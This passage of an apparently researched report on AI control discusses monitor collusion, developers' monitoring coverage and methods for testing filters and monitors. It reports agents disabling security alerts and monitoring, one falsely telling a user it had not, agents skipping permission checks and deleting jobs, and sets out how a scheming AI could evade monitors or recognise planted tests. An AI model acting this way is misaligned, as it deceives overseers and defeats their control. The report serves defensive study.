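The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and weak or absent when researchers had pasted in an action it hadn't produced. A developer who tests self-monitoring on a fixed set of recorded actions could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use, even without an attacker.

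An easy remedy is to have the model rate the action in a new conversation. A separate monitor that reads logged transcripts already does this, so the results matter mainly for agents that approve their own work. Khullar and colleagues doubt that this bias has the same cause as collusion. But the effect is similar, because the model approves harmful actions that it would otherwise have reported.

### Collusion and planted tests

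Two copies of a model could collude without exchanging messages. They have the same weights, so if one would sabotage its developer, the other may well be inclined to help. The monitor only has to recognise that an action comes from a copy of itself and is not part of a test, and then give the action a low suspicion score. But the copies may not share a goal, because a model's behaviour depends partly on its instructions, and a copy told to act as a monitor may do the job honestly.

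One way to test a monitor is to plant known attacks in its traffic and count how many it flags. If an honest monitor catches all 200 planted attacks, one can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1.5% of attacks of the same kind. The same score doesn't support that conclusion for a colluding monitor, because if it recognises the planted attacks, it can flag all 200 and let every real attack through.

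A colluding monitor doesn't need to recognise every test. Suppose it flags any attack it takes for a test and lets through any it takes for real. If it recognises 95% of the tests and mistakes 5% of the real attacks for tests, it will catch 95% of the planted attacks but only 5% of the real ones. Testing accurately measures how many real attacks the monitor catches only if the monitor is equally likely to take a planted attack and a real one for a test. In that case, it can't collude without also failing some of the tests.

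Adding more copies of a colluding monitor doesn't help, because they would all let the same attacks through. A model from another developer may share many of the agent's blind spots, but it is less likely to share a hidden goal. Using one as the monitor may therefore help more against collusion than against attacks missed by mistake.

Researchers have no verified examples of spontaneous collusion to study, just as they have none of strategic deception. There is some evidence of related behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which advanced models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. At least in staged situations, then, current models can misreport when labelling transcripts, which is also a monitor's job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic,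 Google, Meta and OpenAI, raises the possibility of collusion between monitors and agents, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

### How developers monitor their own agents

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to monitor agents on its own systems, and acknowledges that Claude models might, in the worst case, actively undermine its safety work. According to its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was older and weaker than the model they monitored. That probably makes collusion less likely than if a model were monitored by a copy of itself, though two models from one company may still have much in common.

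In that report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that the Claude models that graded Mythos Preview during training and testing could have helped it hide misalignment. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these without relying on a model's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular words. They found few important misses and no sign that a grader had deliberately tampered with scores. This is useful evidence because a colluding grader could not have kept a randomly chosen transcript from the reviewers. But the reviewers could easily miss rare collusion in tens of hours of reading.

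Anthropic also ran a few tests in which a misaligned model acting as a monitor might overlook another copy's bad behaviour. It saw nothing worrying, but it admits that a model wrote the scenarios and that they were probably not very realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so this check for collusion among Claude models relied largely on a Claude model. A colluding model would also have passed the tests if it recognised them.

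A monitor can only catch scheming in the traffic it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, gives the share of Anthropic's internal traffic that the monitors covered.

| What the monitor reads | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | all |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
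| Input and output for tool calls with real effects, from common coding-agent software | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Input and output for other internal requests with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Input and output for all other traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02% |

A monitor that reads a random sample of an agent's calls is more likely to read at least one of them when the task is long. If it reads a quarter of the calls, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of any ten. If it reads 0.2%, it has only an 18% chance of reading at least one of any hundred. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the commentary, all of these incidents occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

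A person may never see what the monitor flags. In the April report, the version of the monitor that reads both input and output flagged about 1% of traffic. A second stage then discarded 95% of the flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and it kept four. But the monitor also flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and neither reached the researchers.

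The monitor did well on most of Anthropic's fixed tests. It caught 97% of attempts at harmful side tasks in SHADE-Arena when the agent reasoned in writing. On a harder benchmark it caught 87%, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the attack. Adaptive tests have defeated model monitors too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who acted in place of a model at Anthropic and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

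Anthropic concedes that its protections "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity", contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. It believes Mythos Preview was unlikely to find and exploit the weaknesses without help. The protections would be weaker if a person or an earlier Claude model had planted instructions for evading them in the training data, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely. Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to attack more than once, which would give the monitor more chances to catch it, but those chances help little if the monitor misses every attack for the same reason.

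The August report also covers an unmonitored agent. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave the agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

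thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. One of its evaluations had unintentionally given models access to the internet 141,006 times, and they had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of advanced agents, as it states in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

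OpenAI has come closer to having a model monitor a copy of itself. The company has used its most powerful model, at one point GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with older models as additional monitors. The older models may be less capable, but they are less likely to fail in exactly the same way.

Agents have also interfered with monitoring directly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it applied that instruction to a different task. Another agent disconnected a program from the monitor to make the program match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence, but says it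 does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

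## What the image-detector record does and does not predict for filters and monitors

A researcher trying to fool an image detector can fail many times in private without consequence, but an AI agent trying to get past its developer's monitor may be caught the first time it fails. The table compares the conditions attackers face with image detectors, filters and monitors.

| | Image detectors | Injection filters | Monitors for scheming |
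|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A researcher altering a picture | Someone planting text in a web page or email | The AI that the monitor watches |
| What they know | Everything, in the standard test | Often the filter itself, since anyone can download several | Uncertain, perhaps the general design |
| Gradients | Yes | Only for filters with public weights, and hard to use on words | Not in use, though training can supply them |
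| Repeated queries | Unlimited | Unlimited on a private copy, few on the real agent | Few in use, many if the monitor's score feeds into training |
| Limit on the change | A small distance from a natural picture | None | None, but the action must still do the harm |
| Cost of detection | None | A blocked message | Possibly shutdown, investigation or retraining |
| Can a tester check success? | Yes, from the label | Usually, in a simulated office | Only in staged tests |

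Even in a staged test, it can be hard to tell whether an attack on a language model worked. Testers often use another model to judge whether the output is harmful, and *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this goes wrong. An attack that fools the defence may also fool the judge, which then records the attack as a failure. A defence that uses the same model as the judge to block whatever the judge would flag gets a perfect score by definition.

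### Carlini's warning

Carlini gave the talk with the cat at an AI alignment workshop in July 2024 (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024)). He said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and had made very limited progress. Yet the problem is unusually clear, because a five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, and anyone who can train a network with gradients can use gradients to attack it.

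People still tested defences incorrectly. Carlini's example was a defence from a leading security conference that year, which labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, but when Carlini ran the inventors' own attack on a small sample, accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini then reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

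That example could be just one bad paper, so *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* also covers the best work. The highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was rising steadily when AutoAttack appeared in 2020. At that rate it would have reached about 90% by 2024, but it levelled off.

Carlini thinks alignment researchers have a harder problem. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an automated attack needs something like that to optimise. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by tiny amounts the way they can change a pixel. He expected papers to claim robustness that nobody could define or check.

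The advice was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. Denying an agent access to a bank account avoids that kind of problem, whereas relying on a monitor to recognise every harmful transfer, however cleverly an expert disguises it, probably doesn't.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They blame the slow progress on researchers who pursued good scores with improvised defences and neglected rigorous evaluation, and they want objectives that are easier to measure. Rando and colleagues also favour small, well-defined problems for scientific work, but they report a more optimistic view of the same facts, which is that the problems may look harder only because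 researchers have moved from toy problems to real security.

After the talk, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be a lot easier, because an image can have a million numbers that vary continuously, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each chosen from about a hundred thousand possibilities. He was concerned about evaluation, though. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but didn't think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

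Testers can now expose a weak language-model defence, as Carlini and others showed the next year by attacking twelve defences. They still struggle to show that a defence that survives their attacks is strong, since outside experts may find jailbreaks that a company's paid attackers missed.

Gleave has since given some grounds for optimism in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, which describes training language models on successive rounds of attacks. When the developer doubled the computing power used for this training, the attacker needed twice as much computing power to achieve the same success rate. Attacks became harder but remained possible. The result also concerns attackers who use computing power to search for an attack, whereas a deployed scheming agent is short of safe opportunities rather than computing power.

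### Few tries and much to lose

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who can fail freely and tries 100 times will succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%.$$

If the operator instead shuts the attacker down at the first detection, the attacker succeeds on its first try 5% of the time and otherwise gets no second try. The detector is fairly good under this rule, even though it is nearly useless when the attacker can keep trying.

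Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it is scheming, builds on this difference in *Catching AIs red-handed*. The post considers an AI that tries to escape, for example by copying its own weights out of the company. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being caught and nothing changes afterwards, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. But if every catch halves the AI's chance on the next attempt, its total chance is about 2%.

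Catching an AI in one attempt could help a lot because the developer can study what it did. Redwood suggests replaying the attempt with small changes to see what else the AI would have done, fixing the security holes it used, and training detectors on the results. The AI may try to spoil the replays by behaving well whenever one looks fake, but it is hard to do that and still join every real attempt by another copy of itself.

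An AI attempting to escape is also more exposed to detection than someone submitting an altered photograph. Redwood expects a serious attempt to take more than five actions, spread over several copies of the AI. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each action, five in a row would get through 3% of the time. If the AI makes many attempts, say 1,000 at random times during its deployment, people who carefully oversee the first 0.25% of that period have a 92% chance of coming across at least one.

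CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that human red teams probably set an upper bound on what a real schemer could do. Red teamers can work on a strategy for months, with full knowledge of the safety measures, and learn from failed attempts. A schemer may have to decide on the spot and may not get another chance if it fails.

### A schemer that waits

The 5% figure applies to an AI that attacks at a random moment. Suppose one in fifty tasks is of a kind where the monitor misses 80% of attacks, perhaps because it doesn't understand the code, and it misses about 3.5% on the rest. It still catches 95% on average. But an AI that recognises the weak spot and waits for such a task has an 80% chance of succeeding on its first try.

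Tests suggest that this kind of patience matters. In *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* (2026), attackers that chose when to start or abandon an attack lowered measured safety by 20 to 28 percentage points without getting any better at the attack itself. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds.

Attempts may not be independent either. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) uses SleightBench, a set of 40 attacks that people designed around the blind spots of advanced monitors. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of them. An AI that knew which 20 could use them repeatedly without being stopped. Even an AI that chose at random would have a 50% chance of picking one of them on its first try. A newer monitor, GPT-6.1 Terra, clearly outperformed all the cheaper ones, so more capable monitors may close some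 of these gaps.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several ways a schemer could learn about its monitor. Its training data may include news reports and papers about the company's safety measures. The company may teach the model about its internal software so that the model can do its job. The model might also infer which measures are likely, or notice them directly, such as when another model's action replaces its own.

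The post compares this with Kerckhoffs's principle and quotes an American version of it, which is to assume that the first unit of any new device goes straight to the Kremlin. It adds that a developer can probably control what its AI learns much better than the United States could keep secrets from the Soviet Union. Some other assumptions seem too generous to the AI. In one study, researchers needed graphics processors to calculate the attacker's ideal rate of attack, and the post considers it absurd to expect a model to do that by reasoning alone.

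In contrast to CeSIA, *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that researchers probably underestimate what a more capable schemer would try, because many tests of monitors use attacks written by current AI agents, whose abilities are limited. Both arguments can be right, because a skilled human team with months to work may well outdo an AI of similar ability that gets one try, while an AI much more capable than that team and today's agents could outdo both.

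The reply to Carlini also assumes that the developer recognises sabotage when it is caught. But an AI can sabotage a job by doing it badly on purpose, which is easy to mistake for a lack of skill. *RSI Control* (2026) tested monitors on agents that sabotaged AI development work. Monitors that read the whole transcript caught 56% to 81% of the successful attacks at a 2% false positive rate. The agent had deliberately underperformed in nine of those attacks, and each monitor caught only one of the nine. Like an image attacker, an AI that sabotages in this way can fail often and lose little.

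A developer may also catch a schemer and keep using it. Redwood mentions that customers' contracts may penalise a company for taking a model offline, and that many people inside the company will oppose a shutdown. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* writes the chance of staying safe as a product:

$$P(\text{safe})=c_0\times c_1\times c_2\times\cdots$$

Here $c_k$ is the chance that the developer catches the next attack before one succeeds, given $k$ earlier catches. If every $c_k$ stayed at 95%, the chance of getting through ten rounds safely would be about 60%. The post predicts that $c_k$ would rise quickly, because even one real example noticeably improved detectors in preliminary experiments. The post's guess is that continuing to use a known schemer would add one to five times the risk the developer ran before the first catch. If that earlier risk was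 5%, continuing would add another 5% to 25%. The post recommends continuing only in desperate circumstances.

### When training rewards fooling the overseer

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that the danger depends on both the AI's ability to exploit its overseer and its incentive to do so. The incentive is greatest when the AI is trained to maximise the overseer's score, because training then keeps any behaviour that raises the score, including fooling the overseer.

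Training a model against a monitor can teach it to fool the monitor even if the model isn't scheming. Training makes a huge number of attempts and gets feedback after each one, so the process is much more like the image researchers' search than an escape attempt. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for methods that train a model on another model's judgement, and low to medium for tools that only inspect the finished model, because the model isn't trained against them.

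An inspection can still become part of training by accident. If an expensive model fails a check, the company will probably adjust the training and check again rather than discard the model. Suppose the check catches a scheming model 95% of the time, and each adjustment leaves the scheming in place but gives the model a new, independent 5% chance of passing. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%.

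FAR.AI trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacker won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but only about 3% against two other strong Go programs that it had never practised against. A member of the team then learned the attacker's strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat one of those two programs. A Go program isn't a monitor, but the difference between 97% and 3% suggests that a developer gains a lot by denying an attacker practice against its monitor.

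*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a lie detector under milder pressure. The training data contained pairs of replies, one honest and one deceptive. A probe flagged suspicious replies for a careful evaluator, and a cheap evaluator judged the rest. In this simulation, the preference labels ranked an undetected lie above the truth 73% of the time, but a detected lie only 12%. The researchers then trained models on these preferences, limiting how far each could move from its original behaviour.

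The probe's threshold was low enough to catch 99% of lies in the original data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of replies from the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 14% of replies from the largest (405 billion). The probe therefore missed at least 14% of the largest model's lies, up from 1% in the original data. The lower share for the largest model is encouraging, because a larger model might have become better at exploiting the probe's weaknesses. But when the probe's training data differed from the task, its false positive rate could become impractically high.

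Training a model directly against a monitor can be worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to evade a monitor of their internal states, or to disguise their written reasoning, when training penalised what the monitor flagged. They also cite a study in which a strong enough limit on how far the model could change prevented this. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models against their lie detectors, so they did not test how those detectors would hold up under such training.

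### Which inferences hold

The record gives strong reason to distrust a defence's high score when none of the test attacks were designed to beat it. Image detectors, injection filters and monitors have all scored well on such tests and then done much worse against attackers who adapted. The scores drop because attackers can use attacks that the test left out, and that is true whether or not the attacks involve pixels or gradients.

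It is also reasonable to expect trouble when a monitor's score is used to train the model it watches, because the attacker then has nearly everything that made image detectors easy to beat. The evidence is less complete than for images, since the lie-detector study found that catching more lies and using larger models both helped.

The image-detector record is weak evidence that a deployed AI that is scheming will beat its monitor. The attackers in the image studies succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but they could practise without limit. Their success makes it likely that a monitor has blind spots, but not that an AI will find one before someone catches it. Image researchers also count every wrong label as a failure, while a monitor can miss many small offences and still do its job if it stops the catastrophic ones. A filter on a public website is closer to the image case, because an attacker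 can practise on a copy of the filter and try again after a failure.

Nothing in the record shows that a reliable monitor is impossible. Tramèr's theorem doesn't extend to text or plans, and a long run of failures can end. FAR.AI points to cryptography, where attackers broke new ciphers for decades, but the standard that the United States adopted in 2001 is still secure in practice. FAR.AI's openly subjective guesses in 2023 were a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it.

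Developers also can't use the record to estimate how likely a given agent is to evade a given monitor. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem even for red-team tests of real monitors. The record also offers no guidance on collusion, which requires a monitor with goals of its own. The institute writes that "we so far have no way to establish trust" in the monitor itself.

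## How a filter or monitor should be tested

Nobody can yet certify a monitor, but researchers know a lot about how tests of defences go wrong. Most of their advice comes from people who had just broken defences themselves. Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with five recommendations, and noted that most of the papers they had tested followed none of them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues expanded such advice into a long checklist. They warned that a defence could probably meet every item and still be useless, and that some of the strongest defences did not meet them all.

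Governments have published less. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse. NIST, the US standards agency, catalogues known attacks and the limits of some defences in a report it plans to update every year. But according to MeriTalk, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was still asking companies in January 2026 how they measure the security of their agents. CAISI's notice in the Federal Register (2026) also mentions agents that pursue misaligned objectives.

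### Fixing the claim and the defence

A tester should start by writing down the threat model. The AI Security Institute suggests turning a usage policy into a requirement and stating which attackers the developer has in mind. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". For an email agent, the requirement might be that an outsider who has a copy of the filter and can send a hundred emails must not be able to get the agent to forward private files.

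The attacks then have to stay within those limits. If a developer claims that a detector withstands changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack under some other limit as a break, though it may still be informative. This is fair to the developer, but the operator still has to check that the claim covers the attackers the system will face. Many early image detectors, in effect, claimed to stop only attackers who didn't know a detector was in use.

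The developer should next freeze the defence, including its threshold, so that the final round of attacks tests the version it intends to use. With Anthropic's first misuse classifiers, people spent thousands of hours attacking one version, but a different version proved usable.

Earlier rounds of testing still help developers find and repair weaknesses, but after the repairs, the attacks from those rounds are a static test. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks against it, they succeeded 96% of the time.

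### Attacking the whole system

Some defences pass weak tests because one component hinders the attacker without making the classifier more robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. Like hiding the classifier's probabilities, this removes the gradient the attacker would follow, but the adversarial examples still exist.

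Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on unusable gradients of this sort. To get past a component like the rounding step, they run the real defence to compute the answer but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Since rounding hardly changes the picture, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps. With this and two other techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

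Testers should attack the complete defence, exactly as it will operate. For a monitor, that includes the choice of which traffic to read, any second stage that discards flags, and the people who review the remaining flags. A test based only on the scores from Anthropic's monitor would have counted the two job deletions as caught, although neither flag reached a researcher.

The attacker also needs an objective, and Tramèr and colleagues advise choosing the simplest one that tracks success. They started each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when that failed, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack isn't working. An objective is wrong if a perfect search, one that always finds the best possible score, could still return a failed attack. For example, Hu and colleagues attacked their own detector using a sum of four parts as the objective,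 and a search could do well on the sum while failing on one part.

In tests with agents, an attack should count as successful only if the harmful action took effect and nobody stopped it. A low suspicion score from the monitor is only a step towards that. Someone also has to check the successes, because an automated attacker may learn to fool the program that grades it. Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks by hand for this reason. CAISI has published an account of how models cheat on tests of agents (NIST, *CAISI Research Blog*).

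People and automated attackers find different weaknesses, so a serious test needs both. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people broke cases that the automated search had missed. The researchers recommend that companies tell human attackers about every defence in the system. They also advise inventors to try to break their own defences by hand, since inventors often know best where a defence might fail.

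Running many similar attacks adds little, so Carlini and colleagues recommend a smaller, more varied set, with at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. Repeating the same attack is useful, though, because language models give different answers to the same input and a single attempt understates the risk. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80% in tests by the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI.

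### Reporting the result

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. On a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, such a detector might catch 20% of attacks without ever flagging a clean picture, or it might catch every attack but flag 80% of clean pictures. A report should therefore give the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve relating the two rates across thresholds.

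The tester should set the threshold on harmless data that is not used in the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not do this in their comparison of lie detectors. The harmless data should also come from the setting where the system will run, because a filter that rarely flags encyclopaedia articles may constantly flag invoices.

When testers try several attacks, they should count a case as broken if any attack succeeds. Suppose two attacks each work on half the cases. If they work on different halves, the defence fails on every case, but a table of averages would show a 50% success rate for each attack.

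Testing a detector on varied data helps reveal whether it has learned a quirk of one dataset, such as the blank border around handwritten digits or the style of a particular language model.

Developers should release the code and the trained model where it is safe. Without the code, testers have to rebuild a defence before they can attack it, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues ask for a single command that runs the entire defence on one input, so that a sceptic can start attacking it on the first day.

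### A protocol for defences that restrict agents

Narisetty and colleagues published a test protocol in June 2026 for defences that limit what an agent may do. It calls for attacks on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, and on another benchmark called ASB. The attacker knows the rules that the defence enforces, and tries several approaches:

- using automated search to find wording that gets past the defence
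- forging the labels that record where a piece of data came from
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for indirect leaks, such as information that an error message gives away.

The tester measures how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how much extra computation the defence needs and how often it asks the user for approval. Counting approval requests is useful because a defence could otherwise score very well by asking the user to approve every action.

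The first trial of the protocol, on Progent, was much smaller and used only the first eight user tasks in each of three kinds of simulated work. Its adaptive attack had a lower average success rate than the standard one, but did slightly better in the banking tasks, at 3.7% compared with 1.9%. Using the better attack for each kind of work raises the average from 4.2%, for the standard attack alone, to 4.8%. Using the better attack for each individual case might raise it further.

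Narisetty and colleagues were right to check why every attack on the undefended agent failed in office work, since the test could have been broken. In the run they examined in detail, the agent had received the injection and ignored it. The agent could also achieve three of the six attack goals when they asked it directly, so the failure of the attacks was a real result.

### Signs that a test was too weak

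A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is bad. The table lists patterns in the results that suggest a bad attack. The first five come from Athalye and colleagues, and the others from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| An attack without the weights beats one with them | The better-informed attacker could have used the same method |
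| Unlimited distortion doesn't give 100% success | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| Random changes find mistakes that the search missed | The search is looking in the wrong places |
| A larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate | The larger limit allows everything the smaller one did |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The search stopped too early |
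| The attack fails even with the defence removed | Something other than the defence is stopping it |
| An adaptive attack does no better than an unadapted one | The adaptation didn't help, or did harm |

Several of the signs in the table apply to text and to agents. If a red team can't complete a sabotage task with the monitor off, its failure with the monitor on isn't evidence that the monitor works. Progent's test showed the last sign in the table.

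The absence of warning signs is weak evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues said that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) showed that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, had none of the five signs but still failed against an attack that averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise.

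### Planting a weakness

A tester can also check an attack by seeing whether it finds a weakness that is known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to do this for image classifiers.

1. Take a photograph and make many randomly altered copies that lie well within the distortion limit.
2. Make at least one more copy that lies exactly at the limit.
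3. Keep the defended network, but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the photograph.

The modified network gives the copy at the limit a different label from the photograph, so that copy is now an adversarial example. If an attack usually can't find it, the attack's failure on the original network can't support a claim that the original has no adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on 95% of photographs. They also compared the attack with random guessing, because the test can't show that an attack is effective if random guessing easily finds the example too.

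Detectors need two versions of the planted-example test. The regular version plants an example that the detector passes. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial setting, so an attack that ignores it could still succeed. In the inverted version, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector flags. An attack that succeeds at both must be taking the detector into account.

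Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Nobody had previously broken two of the defences whose evaluations failed. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the error and allowed more steps, the attack always found the planted example, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector that its inventors had tested with an attack that ignored it. An attack that took the detector into account reduced the system's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

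The planted test can miss flaws in an evaluation. One evaluation passed even though its attack tried to change whatever label the classifier had given, right or wrong, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified network never mislabels the starting photograph, so the test couldn't reveal this flaw. Four of the improved attacks that broke real defences failed the planted test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

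Nobody in this line of work has planted weaknesses in a monitor for scheming, but the technique should work there too. A developer could secretly make the monitor ignore one type of file and see whether the red team notices. If the red team misses most of the planted weaknesses, its failure to beat the real monitor is poor evidence that the monitor is sound.

### What 300 failed attacks can show

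Suppose a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate on such attacks is $m$, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-m)^{300}$. The largest miss rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-m)^{300}=0.05,\qquad m=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%.$$

If a monitor catches all 300 attacks in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of attacks like these. When there are no misses, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of attacks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

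The calculation assumes that the attacks are drawn independently from the same population. If the 300 attacks are really 30 ideas, each reworded ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 attacks would, and the bound for 30 attacks is 9.5%.

A monitor's score on a random sample of attacks also doesn't show how well it would stop an attacker who chooses which attack to use. Suppose the monitor catches every attack except one type, which makes up one in 200. A random sample of 300 attacks has a 22% chance of containing none of that type, so the monitor could get a perfect score even though an attacker who found the type would succeed every time.

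Three hundred failed steps in one adaptive search don't give a 1% upper bound on the attack success rate, because each step builds on the last and together they amount to one failed search. The tester should report how long the attackers worked, what they knew and how many separate approaches they tried.

Measuring the false positive rate takes far larger samples, though harmless inputs are much easier to collect. If one action in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor may need a false positive rate of about 0.009% to be useful. A tester would need about 33,000 harmless actions with no false positives to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

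### Additional tests for monitors of scheming

The rules so far assume that the monitor is doing its best. A monitor that may itself be scheming needs further tests. Little published guidance covers them, so what follows partly extends the older rules.

The red team should be independent of the monitor's builders and should know how the monitor works. The AI Security Institute already recommends using third parties to gather or assess evidence on safeguards against misuse. When testing a monitor for scheming, the red team should act through the agent's own tools and permissions. It should report the chance that a first serious attempt goes unnoticed, as well as what it achieved with practice, because a real schemer may get only one attempt. It should also choose when to attack, because a patient schemer would wait for a good opportunity.

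Testers need to estimate honest error and collusion separately. One way is to show the monitor 300 attacks that it knows are tests and hide 300 equally difficult ones in ordinary traffic. A colluding monitor has good reason to do well on the open tests, so most of its misses there should be honest. Suppose it misses 4% of the open attacks and 14% of the hidden ones. The extra ten points could come from collusion, a habit of working more carefully when watched, or the distraction of the surrounding traffic, but not from lack of skill. Running a trusted model on the same two sets would help separate these explanations. If the trusted model shows a similar gap, the difference probably comes from how the tester presented the attacks.

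If the monitor does equally well on both sets, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the hidden attacks as tests. How much this matters depends on how well it can tell planted attacks from real ones. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap that any rule available to the monitor could produce between the share of planted attacks it picks out and the share of real ones. Flagging is itself such a rule, so

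$$D_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ D_{\text{planted}}-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the share of attacks that the monitor flags. Suppose it flags 95% of planted attacks, and the best available rule identifies 60% of planted attacks as tests but also mistakes 50% of real ones for tests. Then $\delta$ is 10 percentage points, and the monitor must catch at least 85% of real attacks, whatever its intentions. For a monitor that recognises nearly every test and rarely mistakes a real attack for one, the guarantee all but disappears.

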